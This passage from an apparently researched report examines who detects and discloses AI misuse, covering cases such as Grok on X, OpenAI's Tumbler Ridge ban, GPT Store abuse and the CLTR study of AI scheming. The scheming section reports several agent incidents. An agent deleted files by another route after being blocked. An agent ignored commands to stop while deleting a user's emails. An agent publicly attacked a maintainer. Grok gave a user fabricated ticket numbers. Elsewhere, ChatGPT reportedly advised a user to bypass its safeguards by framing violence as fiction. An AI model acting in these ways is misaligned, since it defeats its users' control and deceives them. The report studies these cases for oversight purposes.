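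Ofcom then did its own outside detection, announcing an audit in which its researchers would test X, and Grok on X, in February and March with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content and related complaints. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and hopes to publish an update before the end of the year.

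The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved when Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week, but Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the ones it has. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters investigation that found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

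## Warnings that companies had and did not make public

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence, and decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself. Unlike Grok's public images on X, her conversations with ChatGPT were visible only to OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban ten days after the attack.

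If a provider's staff recognise misuse but don't tell the people who could do something about it, the provider has failed to disclose the misuse, not to detect it. A provider can disclose misuse without making it public. OpenAI could hardly have published the conversations of a user who was then 17, but it could have told the police.

### What OpenAI saw and decided

OpenAI's fullest explanation is a letter that Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. She wrote that an automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police.

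According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the user described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting Canadian police. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that some of them saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the leaders who overruled the safety team.

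OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The Standard quotes the test as "credible or imminent", which would be much easier to meet, but O'Leary's letter also uses "credible and imminent". She described referrals as difficult decisions in which the company tries to protect both users' privacy and public safety.

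The decision may have been correct by that test, since the attack was eight months away. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiring in the attack, and they say he began discussing preparations with the attacker in November 2025. If she had no plan in June, the reviewers could not have found an imminent one. A rule that requires imminent danger works for users who are about to act, but it will often miss someone who becomes dangerous slowly.

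### How the public found out

After the attack, OpenAI gave information about the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but made no public announcement. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, a digest of other outlets' reports, says the company met provincial officials the next day and did not mention the flagged conversations. AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI confirmed on 20 February, the day of the Wall Street Journal article, that it had considered alerting the police.

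OpenAI's monitoring detected the violent messages first, probably within days. The newspaper made the case public eight months later, reportedly relying on sources inside the company. Without them, the public might have learned of the ban only through the police investigation or a lawsuit, if at all.

OpenAI's own monitoring led it to ban the account. It made its later promises after the newspaper article prompted pressure from the Canadian government. Solomon met OpenAI's leaders on 24 February and said he was disappointed that they had presented "no substantial new safety measures", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that trigger automated alerts.

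O'Leary also said OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible. A case could now qualify even if the user had not mentioned the target, means and timing of planned violence, and mental health experts helped to assess difficult cases. She said OpenAI would refer the June account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it may have relaxed them before the attack. If it had then reviewed the accounts it had already banned, it might have reported this one to the police in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked Altman in March for a similar review, covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year. In April, Altman apologised to the town in a letter to a local newspaper, saying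 he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had visited the home several times over the attacker's mental health, most recently in spring 2025. They had also seized guns there and later returned them, which a relative said happened about a month before the attack. Accounts conflict on whether she used one of those guns. A warning from OpenAI might have given police a reason to keep the guns, or it might have made no difference to officers who already knew her.

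### Why a better classifier would not have been enough

OpenAI's classifier correctly flagged conversations from the first account for review. A more accurate classifier would have sent the same conversations to the same reviewers, who would have applied the same threshold. The reviewers lacked information about the user's life, presumably including the police history. The police knew about the guns and the mental health calls but not about the conversations, and only a referral could have brought this information together.

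OpenAI's system for catching banned users also missed a second ChatGPT account that the attacker had used. The company discovered the account after the police released her name. It is unclear what she wrote there, but two later press reports may describe some of it.

In September 2026, the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026), the magazine claimed that ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to get past its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The magazine did not disclose its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the magazine's reporter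 was still trying to get answers from OpenAI.

*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another media report in November. That report alleges that ChatGPT advised the attacker on 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If the dates are right, at least some of these conversations probably took place on the second account, after the ban.

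Better monitoring might have caught that account and given OpenAI another chance to call the police. But its staff would still have had to decide to call, and to distinguish a person disguising real intentions as fiction from the far larger number of people who simply write violent fiction.

The ban stopped the user from using an account that OpenAI had identified as worrying, but she kept using ChatGPT through another account that OpenAI had not identified. A provider that bans a potentially violent person and tells nobody may then know less about that person than before.

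### The privacy case against more referrals

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend or a doctor, including revenge fantasies and unwanted thoughts of violence. Very few of these people will hurt anyone. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's products must serve "hundreds of millions of users", and at that scale even a tiny error rate affects many people.

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 50 of them will try to kill someone this year. The company refers 45 of those 50 to the police and wrongly refers one in 100,000 of the others. The police would then receive about 5,000 reports about harmless people, more than 100 for each real attacker referred. These numbers are invented, but reviewers would struggle to achieve such a low error rate from text alone.

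A mistaken report to the police can send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis and leave a police record that affects the person's work or travel. The same company also serves users in countries where the police persecute dissidents and gay people. Once it routinely passes private conversations to the police, those governments will ask it to do the same for them.

Another objection is constitutional. Police in a democracy usually need a judge's permission to search someone's private writing. If a company scans everyone's conversations and hands over the suspicious ones, the police get the results of a search that no judge approved. Voluntary reporting makes this possible, and government pressure to report more makes the company appear increasingly to be acting for the police.

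Reporting more users to the police could even make people less safe. Users who expect to be reported may stop confiding in a chatbot that might have directed them to help. Those who really plan to do harm can switch to an open-weight model, which no provider monitors. The police could get more reports about people who are merely upset and fewer about dangerous ones.

Companies also risk more by failing to report a dangerous user than by reporting a harmless one. An article in the Epoch Times argues that a bill now before Canada's parliament will push AI companies to do more than the law requires, because its duties are unclear and its fines can reach 3% of global revenue. Lawsuits have a similar effect. Victims' families and British Columbia have filed more than 30 against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, whereas a harmless user may never find out who reported them, and so may never sue.

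These are strong reasons not to send every alert to the police, or to set a very low threshold for referral. They count for less in the Tumbler Ridge case, where a referral would have followed a review by staff instead of being automatic. About a dozen employees had already discussed the conversations, so the user had lost much of her privacy, and some of the employees thought the police should know.

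Still, the attack makes the decision look worse than it may have looked in June 2025. To judge it fairly, we would need to know how many other people OpenAI banned for similar messages without calling the police, and how many of them later hurt anyone. O'Leary's letter gave neither figure. OpenAI's decision not to refer her is hard to defend if there were only ten such people, but if there were ten thousand, a rule broad enough to include her might have sent the police to thousands of harmless people.

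### What Canada has proposed

Four days after the newspaper article, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged the government to include chatbots in its planned online safety law. The Logic reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The government introduced its bill on 10 June.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to publish guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This wording does not require the danger to be imminent, whereas even OpenAI's relaxed criteria, as O'Leary described them, concerned imminent violence. The Commission could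 set a narrower test, and would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

The guidelines would cover when a company "should" report, but the bill contains no general duty to report and would not require companies to search for harmful content. But when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This could help some users without involving the police.

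The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with chatbots. The alleged accomplice in the Tumbler Ridge case discussed the preparations with the attacker in direct messages on Discord, a chat platform. If the bill becomes law, companies could therefore face closer regulation of chatbot conversations than of private messages in which people plan an attack.

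Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* notes that the bill relies on public disclosure instead of a duty to report. Each chatbot company would have to publish a safety plan that includes any criteria it had for contacting the police and the number of times it had contacted them. But the bill does not require companies to count the cases that staff considered and decided not to refer. OpenAI's June 2025 case was one of these, so it would not have appeared in the statistics. The government could later require that count by regulation.

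British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). After the Mother Jones article, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija could not establish whether he meant this bill or a new one (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

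By 5 December, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) identifies the main disputes as a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech. The threshold for calling the police, which matters most for a case like Tumbler Ridge, has received less attention.

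### Meta's rules for conversations with children

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of a leaked Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. One rule allowed a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules.

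Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children had been included in error. Global News, which carried the Reuters article, reports that Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Senator Markey wrote in a letter to Meta that it had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public, but the removal came earlier, in response to Reuters' questions, which makes the reason for it unusually clear. The Decoder (2025) reports that Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about romance or self-harm.

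Reuters told the public, but nobody has established who first recognised the problem. The people who approved the rules evidently did not object, or not strongly enough, and whoever passed the document on may have been the first to see it as wrong. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded every version of the rules and the names of those who had approved them, and asked how long they had been in effect. Without a start date, we can't calculate how late the problem was discovered.

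The leak exposed a company's own conduct, so it does not belong in a count of customers' misuse that providers missed. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek distinguishes between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces it itself. The leaked document doesn't show how many children had "sensual" chats with the bots, or whether the bots followed the rules consistently.

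A classifier that applied Meta's rules more accurately would not have helped here either, because the rules allowed these conversations.

An outsider posing as a child could have got a romantic reply from Meta's chatbot, but would probably have thought it was a malfunction. Only the leaked document showed that staff had approved such replies. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called documents like this some of the best evidence of how companies expect their models to behave, and wanted AI companies to be more open about such decisions. If Meta had published its rules, parents could have objected to them without a leak.

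## Open-source searches for exposed models and AI misbehaviour

Most of the outsiders described so far started from a single lead, such as a leaked document or a hacker's badly configured server. Researchers can also use one method to examine thousands of servers, chatbots or posts and count what they find, as CCDH did with its sample of Grok's images. This can show how common a problem is and find cases too small to interest a newspaper.

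### Servers that no provider watches

People who run an open-weight model on their own computer often use Ollama, a free program that loads the model and passes requests to it. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. The owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and strangers may then be able to use the model without a password.

*Silent Brothers* describes a search for these open servers by SentinelOne, a security firm, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. They published the results in January 2026.

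Far fewer servers were open at any one time than the researchers counted in total. They saw 36% of the servers only once. They saw about 23,000 others more than 100 times each, and these made up three quarters of all sightings. A home computer may also have been counted as several servers if its internet address changed. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate count, found about 10,600 servers.

The researchers inferred possible misuse from how owners had set up the models, because they could not see what anyone asked them. They could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, for about a quarter of the models. According to a Reuters article in Carrier Management (2026), they judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models they observed, though the prompts they couldn't read may include more. At least 201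 servers used ready-made "uncensored" prompts that remove a model's safety restrictions.

An uncensored prompt shows what a model's owner allows, but it doesn't show how people have used the model. The owner might be planning a fraud or writing violent fiction. A server with an ordinary prompt can also be misused, because a criminal who finds it open can use it to write phishing emails at the owner's expense. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the scan could not measure how much. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, goes beyond this evidence by stating that hackers are exploiting thousands of the models for crimes such as scams and phishing.

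No provider could have done this monitoring. The most common models were Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, whose developers can't monitor or switch off downloaded copies. The closest equivalent to a provider is the company that rents out the server. About a third of the open servers ran on the largest cloud platforms, which can shut down a rented machine. But a platform has no control over servers rented from other companies or run on home computers.

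The researchers therefore had no one they could report all the servers to. SentinelOne notes that security teams often have no contractual or legal power over a model on a home network, and the researchers could not establish the type of network for almost a fifth of the servers. Meta declined to answer Reuters' questions about how people might report abuse of open models and pointed to the safety tools it offers developers.

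The scan also misses everyone who keeps Ollama's default setting. If GoLaxy ran its own copy of DeepSeek's model for propaganda, it had no need to make that copy publicly accessible, and a scan like this one would not find it.

### Rule-breaking chatbots in OpenAI's store

OpenAI can inspect and remove any chatbot in its GPT Store, which opened in January 2024. The store offers "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that users have customised with their own instructions, files or tools. GPTs that broke the store's rules appeared within two days of the launch. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how many GPTs broke the rules.

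The store's homepage shows only about 200 GPTs, so the researchers wrote a program that entered 10,000 common English words in the search box every two weeks and recorded the results. Between March and October 2024 it collected 755,297 GPTs. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions, and score how likely it was to break each of several rules. Two of the researchers checked the 3,166 GPTs with high scores, and both judged 2,051 of them to be misused, or about one in 370 of all the GPTs collected.

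The total includes both serious and fairly minor misuse. The researchers classed 710 GPTs as illegal activity, 544 as fraud and 338 as economic harm, a group that included sports betting tools. The most popular GPT, with about 300,000 interactions, disguised AI-written text to evade detection software. Not every GPT did what it advertised. When the researchers tried the suggested questions, GPTs in the malware group answered more than 80% of the time, but those in the hate speech group answered less than half the time.

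The true number of misused GPTs is probably higher. In a test on 459 GPTs that the researchers had checked by hand, their scoring method caught 83% of the misused ones. But every GPT in that test had scored at least 0.5 out of 1, so the test could not reveal misused GPTs that scored lower. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which researchers checked 1,000 GPTs by hand and found eight misused. At that rate, the larger collection would contain about 6,000 misused GPTs, though the earlier study may have used a different definition of misuse or chosen its sample differently.

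Some builders hide what a GPT is for. To find such GPTs, the researchers looked up the websites that builders had linked to their profiles. They found 446 GPTs linked to 50 domains that at least four security companies considered malicious. One builder had made 21 GPTs that promoted a trading platform and linked to a harmless-looking site, which redirected visitors to a suspected phishing site. A GPT with an innocent description and no link would escape both searches. Catching it would require questioning every GPT directly, which would have taken years under OpenAI's usage limits.

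OpenAI's response is easier to trace than X's response to the Grok pictures because the program kept checking the store. On 11 September 2024, the researchers sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 GPTs. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest removal of misused GPTs during the study. Builders can withdraw their own GPTs, but hundreds of builders are very unlikely to have done so in the same fortnight by coincidence.

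Many of these GPTs had been in the store for months. OpenAI could have found them with the same method, which used one of its own cheaper models. Removal did not always last. A GPT called "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" disappeared around the end of July 2024, and within days its builder published another called "Vortex GPT".

### Searching X for disobedient models

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, searched conversations that users had posted on X for cases in which AI models had acted against instructions or deceived people (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026, *Scheming in the wild*). The study covers misbehaviour by models rather than misuse by people, but other researchers could adapt its method to look for misuse.

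The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a model's users or developers want. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only disobedient or only secret. In one example, an AI system recognised that it was blocked from deleting files, then deleted them another way.

The researchers reduced millions of posts to a few hundred incidents in four stages:

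| Stage | What the researchers did | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 posts |
| Pre-screening | Removed posts that seemed unrelated to scheming | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Kept posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 posts |
| Removing duplicates | Combined posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI and contained either a word or phrase connected with scheming, such as "deceive" or "without permission", or a sign of alarm, such as "terrifying" or a skull emoji. Each post also needed an image or a link to a shared chat, because the researchers wanted transcripts of what the user and the model had written.

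A cheap language model then pre-screened the posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. The study loosely calls the 183,420 remaining posts "transcripts". Each had an image or a chat link, but a model did not check whether it showed a conversation until the next stage.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored each post, including its images, from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of behaviour that was probably not an ordinary error, but with some weakness, such as an incomplete transcript. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5 and none scored 9. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that had offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

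To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and Opus's agreement with their combined ratings was 0.77. The researchers chose Opus because it did best out of nine models on those same 52 posts, so the 0.77 is somewhat inflated.

A test this small also can't show how many false alarms to expect when only about one post in 200 qualifies. If Opus wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one irrelevant post in 500, about 370 of the 895 would be false alarms.

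In one incident, which accounted for 112 posts, an agent built with OpenClaw, a free agent framework, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring commands to stop. To remove duplicates, the researchers used software to group posts with similar descriptions, then merge groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. They describe a final manual check of the larger groups, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

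The study still counts some incidents more than once. It treats five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five incidents, but describes two of them as later reports of events already on the list and a third as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. A few errors like this would barely change the total.

Users noticed these incidents before the researchers did and made them public by posting about them. Many probably noticed at once, since a missing folder is hard to overlook. Deception can last longer. For several months, Grok gave one user made-up ticket numbers and review times for suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, before the user confronted it.

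### Did growing attention cause the rise?

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed pre-screening, which the researchers use to measure how much people were discussing scheming, rose 1.7-fold, from about 31,200 to 53,400. The proportion of these posts that yielded an incident nearly tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, so a greater volume of similar posts does not fully explain the increase in incidents.

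This makes it unlikely that incidents rose only because there was more talk about scheming. But people may have become more likely to post good evidence. Suppose 1,000 developers see an agent disobey them in October, and another 1,000 do in February. In October, 65 post a screenshot. By February, disobedient agents have become a popular topic, and 319 do. The number of recorded incidents rises 4.9-fold although the agents behave no worse. Total discussion can grow much more slowly because most of it consists of posts without such screenshots.

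The study's statistical tests show that the rise is far too large to be chance, but they can't show what caused it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that changes in reporting could explain it, as could wider use of agents. OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during the study. If five times as many people began using agents, incidents could rise fivefold without any one agent becoming more likely to misbehave.

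To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many tasks agents carried out each month, which only the providers know. CLTR now runs a continuing search, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the British government's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory wants AI companies to monitor serious incidents themselves and disclose them.

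Later counts do not show steady growth. The study estimated that incidents were increasing by about 47% a month, a rate that would have produced well over 1,000 in July 2026. The Observatory recorded a little over 300 that month, almost double June's figure, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The July count is close to the 319 incidents in the study's last month. If the Observatory counts in the same way, the monthly total must have fallen during the spring before it rose again.

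### What a screenshot can prove

Users can't alter a shared chat link, because the AI company hosts the page, but they can easily fake a screenshot. The researchers instructed the scoring model to reject jokes, advertising and implausible evidence. This should remove clumsy fakes, but someone who wants to embarrass a company will make a plausible one. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents, but did not routinely contact the people who posted them. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Any single report may be wrong, but many reports together can reveal something worth investigating.

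Even a genuine screenshot can mislead, because the user may have cropped out the instruction that caused the behaviour. Several of the study's examples rely on a model "admitting" its motives after the user accused it. One agent recommended a design that kept it at the centre of a system and said, when challenged, that it had a "control bias". Like Grok's apology, this may only be the answer that the user's question prompted. The matplotlib case has better support because the blog post was public, Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions.

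Even when an incident is real, the model may have made a mistake rather than pursued a goal of its own. In one of the most damaging cases, Claude Code ran a command that deleted an entire online system containing two and a half years of students' work. Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's whole drive when it was supposed to clear a cache of temporary files. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor understanding of instructions may explain such cases better than scheming does.

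Relying on X also skews the results. Its users include many technology workers and AI enthusiasts, and Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the more than 1,600 cases that the Observatory had recorded in 2026. The method is therefore much more likely to detect a coding agent that deletes files than a model that misbehaves in a hospital or a government office, where staff may not recognise the problem or may not be free to post about it. The published search terms are all in English. The researchers suggest adding Reddit and the software site GitHub, which would reach more people, though still mostly technical ones.

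Even so, the study captures many small incidents that news-based databases miss or combine. For example, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers all of July's cases in a single entry.

### Could the same method catch misuse?

The researchers told the scoring model to give 0 to jailbreaks and deliberate misuse, unless the AI had gone beyond what the user engineered. That instruction would be easy to change, but evidence of misuse would be much harder to get because someone has to post it. A developer has good reason to complain publicly when an agent deletes their files, while a fraudster has little reason to post about a convincing scam letter written by a chatbot.

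The method should therefore work best when the victim has the transcript. Someone who has chatted with an automated scam account can post the conversation, and so can the owner of an agent that an attacker has hijacked with a hidden instruction. The study found one case of this general kind, in which a stranger asked an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund for a small payment and manipulated it into sending tokens worth about $270,000. The researchers included the case because the agent had sent far more than the stranger requested.

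The method could also find misuse that people show off, such as a new jailbreak, or that they commit in public, as Grok's users did. It would have had little chance of finding Unit 8200's archive, the hacking in Mexico or the Tumbler Ridge conversations, because the people involved had no reason to post the evidence. It would also be poor at finding propaganda, even on X, because a propaganda post looks like an ordinary opinion and has no transcript attached. A search like GPTracker is better for finding tools that people offer to others, since the builder of a fraud chatbot usually has to describe it to attract users.

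These searches also raise privacy problems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames before reviewing posts and used only AI models that do not keep such material for training. They argue that people who post these transcripts want others to examine them. But the published study links to the posts it describes, so a reader can find out who wrote them with one click. Shen and colleagues had approval from their institution's ethics board. They recorded whether a GPT's builder had linked a social media account, but not which account.

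A search for misuse would need stricter safeguards than a search for AI misbehaviour. A screenshot of an agent deleting files mainly embarrasses the agent's developer, but one that accuses a named person of running a scam can seriously harm that person, even if it is fake. Researchers could reduce this risk by sending screenshots that accuse someone privately to the AI provider, which can compare them with its own records before acting.

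## How much misuse is first found from outside

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct count so far of who exposes AI incidents. It examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 and found that AI developers were the first to tell the public about only six of them.

The incidents came from the AIAAIC repository, a crowdsourced public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Two researchers read each report independently and then met to settle disagreements. If several parties exposed an incident together, the researchers credited each one, so the counts add up to more than 202.

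| Who told the public | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| Mass media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| AI developers | 6 | 3% |
| Organisations that had adopted AI | 4 | 2% |
| Organisations that held large datasets | 3 | 1% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
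| "White hat" hackers, who look for weaknesses in order to get them fixed | 2 | 1% |
| Not stated | 14 | 7% |

Of the 188 incidents with a stated source, developers, adopters and dataset holders disclosed 13. The other 175 (93%) became public without any known help from those organisations. These figures exclude 14 incidents with no stated source.

### Why incident databases favour outsiders

This does not mean that outsiders find 93% of AI misuse. Most of the incidents were not misuse by a customer, and people abusing AI tools caused only 54 of them (27%). In 81 incidents, a cause was that an organisation had not properly informed people or obtained their consent, for example when a social media company trained a model on its users' profiles. A company has little reason to announce that it has done this.

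Separate figures for misuse would help, but the paper's breakdowns by type conflict. According to the text, victims and the public exposed 37 cases of "problematic AI implementation", but the paper's total for that type is only 30. The text also says they exposed 12 cases of fake images and impersonation, the type closest to the Grok case, but a chart caption gives 18 for only the subset in which a malicious person was responsible.

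The sample also included only reports that the repository had labelled as privacy or ethics issues, so a hacking campaign with neither label would be missing. When the researchers checked 20 other reports, 12 fitted their definitions too.

Hadan and colleagues recorded who disclosed each case publicly, not who detected it first. By their rule, the Tumbler Ridge case would count as a media discovery, although OpenAI noticed it first. The rule would also credit OpenAI with discovering the Chinese police campaign against dissidents, although Voice of America had already reported on one of its hoaxes.

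The biggest problem is that the repository lists only incidents that someone has reported in public. If a provider bans a fraudster and tells nobody, the case is not listed. Providers' successes are therefore mostly absent, and outsiders would appear to find nearly everything even if providers were catching most of the misuse.

Later researchers do not seem to have repeated this count, but some have measured how often companies report incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three incident databases and compared 1,901 incidents with the US investor filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported 33 of them (1.7%) in those filings.

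That figure is weak evidence of who noticed first. A company must tell investors about risks that matter to the business, but not about every harm to other people. If someone loses money to a deepfake advert on Facebook, it may cost Meta nothing. A company can also file its report after the press has covered the incident. The study left out companies that did not make such filings, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

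The editors of the AI Incident Database began recording companies' official responses in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then have had one, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). But a company may notice a problem, fix it and never comment, so its silence doesn't show that it learned of the problem from a newspaper.

### Why providers' totals favour providers

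Providers' own figures give the opposite impression. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, and its later totals of 690,000 and 1.45 million bring the sum to about 3.2 million in 18 months. If outsiders had prompted a thousand of those bans, and we counted every ban as one discovery of misuse, the outside share would be about 0.03%.

Bans are a poor unit for measuring how much misuse is first found from outside. Some only enforce country restrictions, some are mistakes, and one person can account for many, like the malware developer who kept opening new ChatGPT accounts. Ban totals also include misuse regardless of who found it. When Anthropic banned the accounts behind the Mexican hacking campaign, apparently because of Gambit's findings, it counted those bans in the same statistics as bans prompted by its own classifiers.

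OpenAI's count of just over 40 networks is closer to a count of incidents. But it leaves out any network that a journalist exposed and OpenAI never wrote about, just as the AIAAIC repository leaves out silent bans. OpenAI's count also doesn't show who found the networks. In its more recent reports, OpenAI's own monitoring could have found anywhere from one to 24 of 28 cases.

Providers could remove much of this uncertainty by stating how each investigation began. Anthropic already does something similar in its European transparency report, which separates user reports from the company's own detection.

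### The cases compared

Individual cases contain detail that both kinds of totals lack. The table compares the main cases of misuse from the preceding sections on the same three questions. "As far as is known" means someone else may have noticed earlier and kept quiet.

| Case | Who first noticed | Who first told the public | What made the company act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli phone-call archive on Azure | Unclear: perhaps Microsoft staff in Israel, otherwise the reporters' sources | AP, then the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call in more detail | The Guardian's article, after earlier protests |
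| Chinese espionage with Claude | Anthropic, as far as is known | Anthropic | Its own monitoring |
| Hacking of Mexican government bodies | Gambit or Trend Micro, as far as is known | Gambit | Apparently Gambit's findings (Anthropic); unclear (OpenAI) |
| Chinese police campaign against critics | Outsiders noticed one hoax by 2023; OpenAI found the wider campaign | OpenAI, apart from that hoax | Not stated |
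| International Burke Institute | OpenAI, as far as is known | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America | Fact-checkers and officials noticed some fakes; OpenAI found the Russian link | OpenAI, apart from those fakes | Not stated |
| Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation | OpenAI, as far as is known | OpenAI | Not stated |
| Cambodian scam group (July 2026 report) | WhatsApp, as far as is known | OpenAI | WhatsApp's tip |
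| GoLaxy's propaganda system | Probably an employee | Vanderbilt researchers and the New York Times | No provider is known to have acted |
| Sexualised images by Grok on X | X users, including victims | X users | Probably pressure from the public, press and governments |
| Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI | The Wall Street Journal | Its own monitoring (the ban); press and government pressure (later promises) |
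| Rule-breaking chatbots in the GPT Store | For most of them, Shen and colleagues, as far as is known | Shen and colleagues | The researchers' list |

The table omits Meta's chatbot rules because Meta wrote them. It also omits the searches for exposed servers and for models that did not follow instructions, because neither was a search for confirmed misuse.

Outsiders were mainly responsible for making six of the 12 cases public, and providers for the other six. The even split is an accident of selection. The cases were chosen because they are well documented and came to light in different ways, not drawn at random from all misuse.

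The shares depend heavily on which cases are included and how they are counted. Adding the other 25 cases from OpenAI's reports of June 2025 to August 2026 would raise the providers' share from half to as much as 84% (31 of 37). Keeping the original list but counting each of the 2,051 misused GPTs as a separate case would raise the outsiders' share to over 99%.

The "who first noticed" column is even less suitable for a percentage. In several rows, different people noticed different parts of the operation, and deciding which part counts as the misuse takes judgement. The answers also depend on who has chosen to speak. If Microsoft published what its employees in Israel had known, the first row might change from an outside discovery to an inside one.

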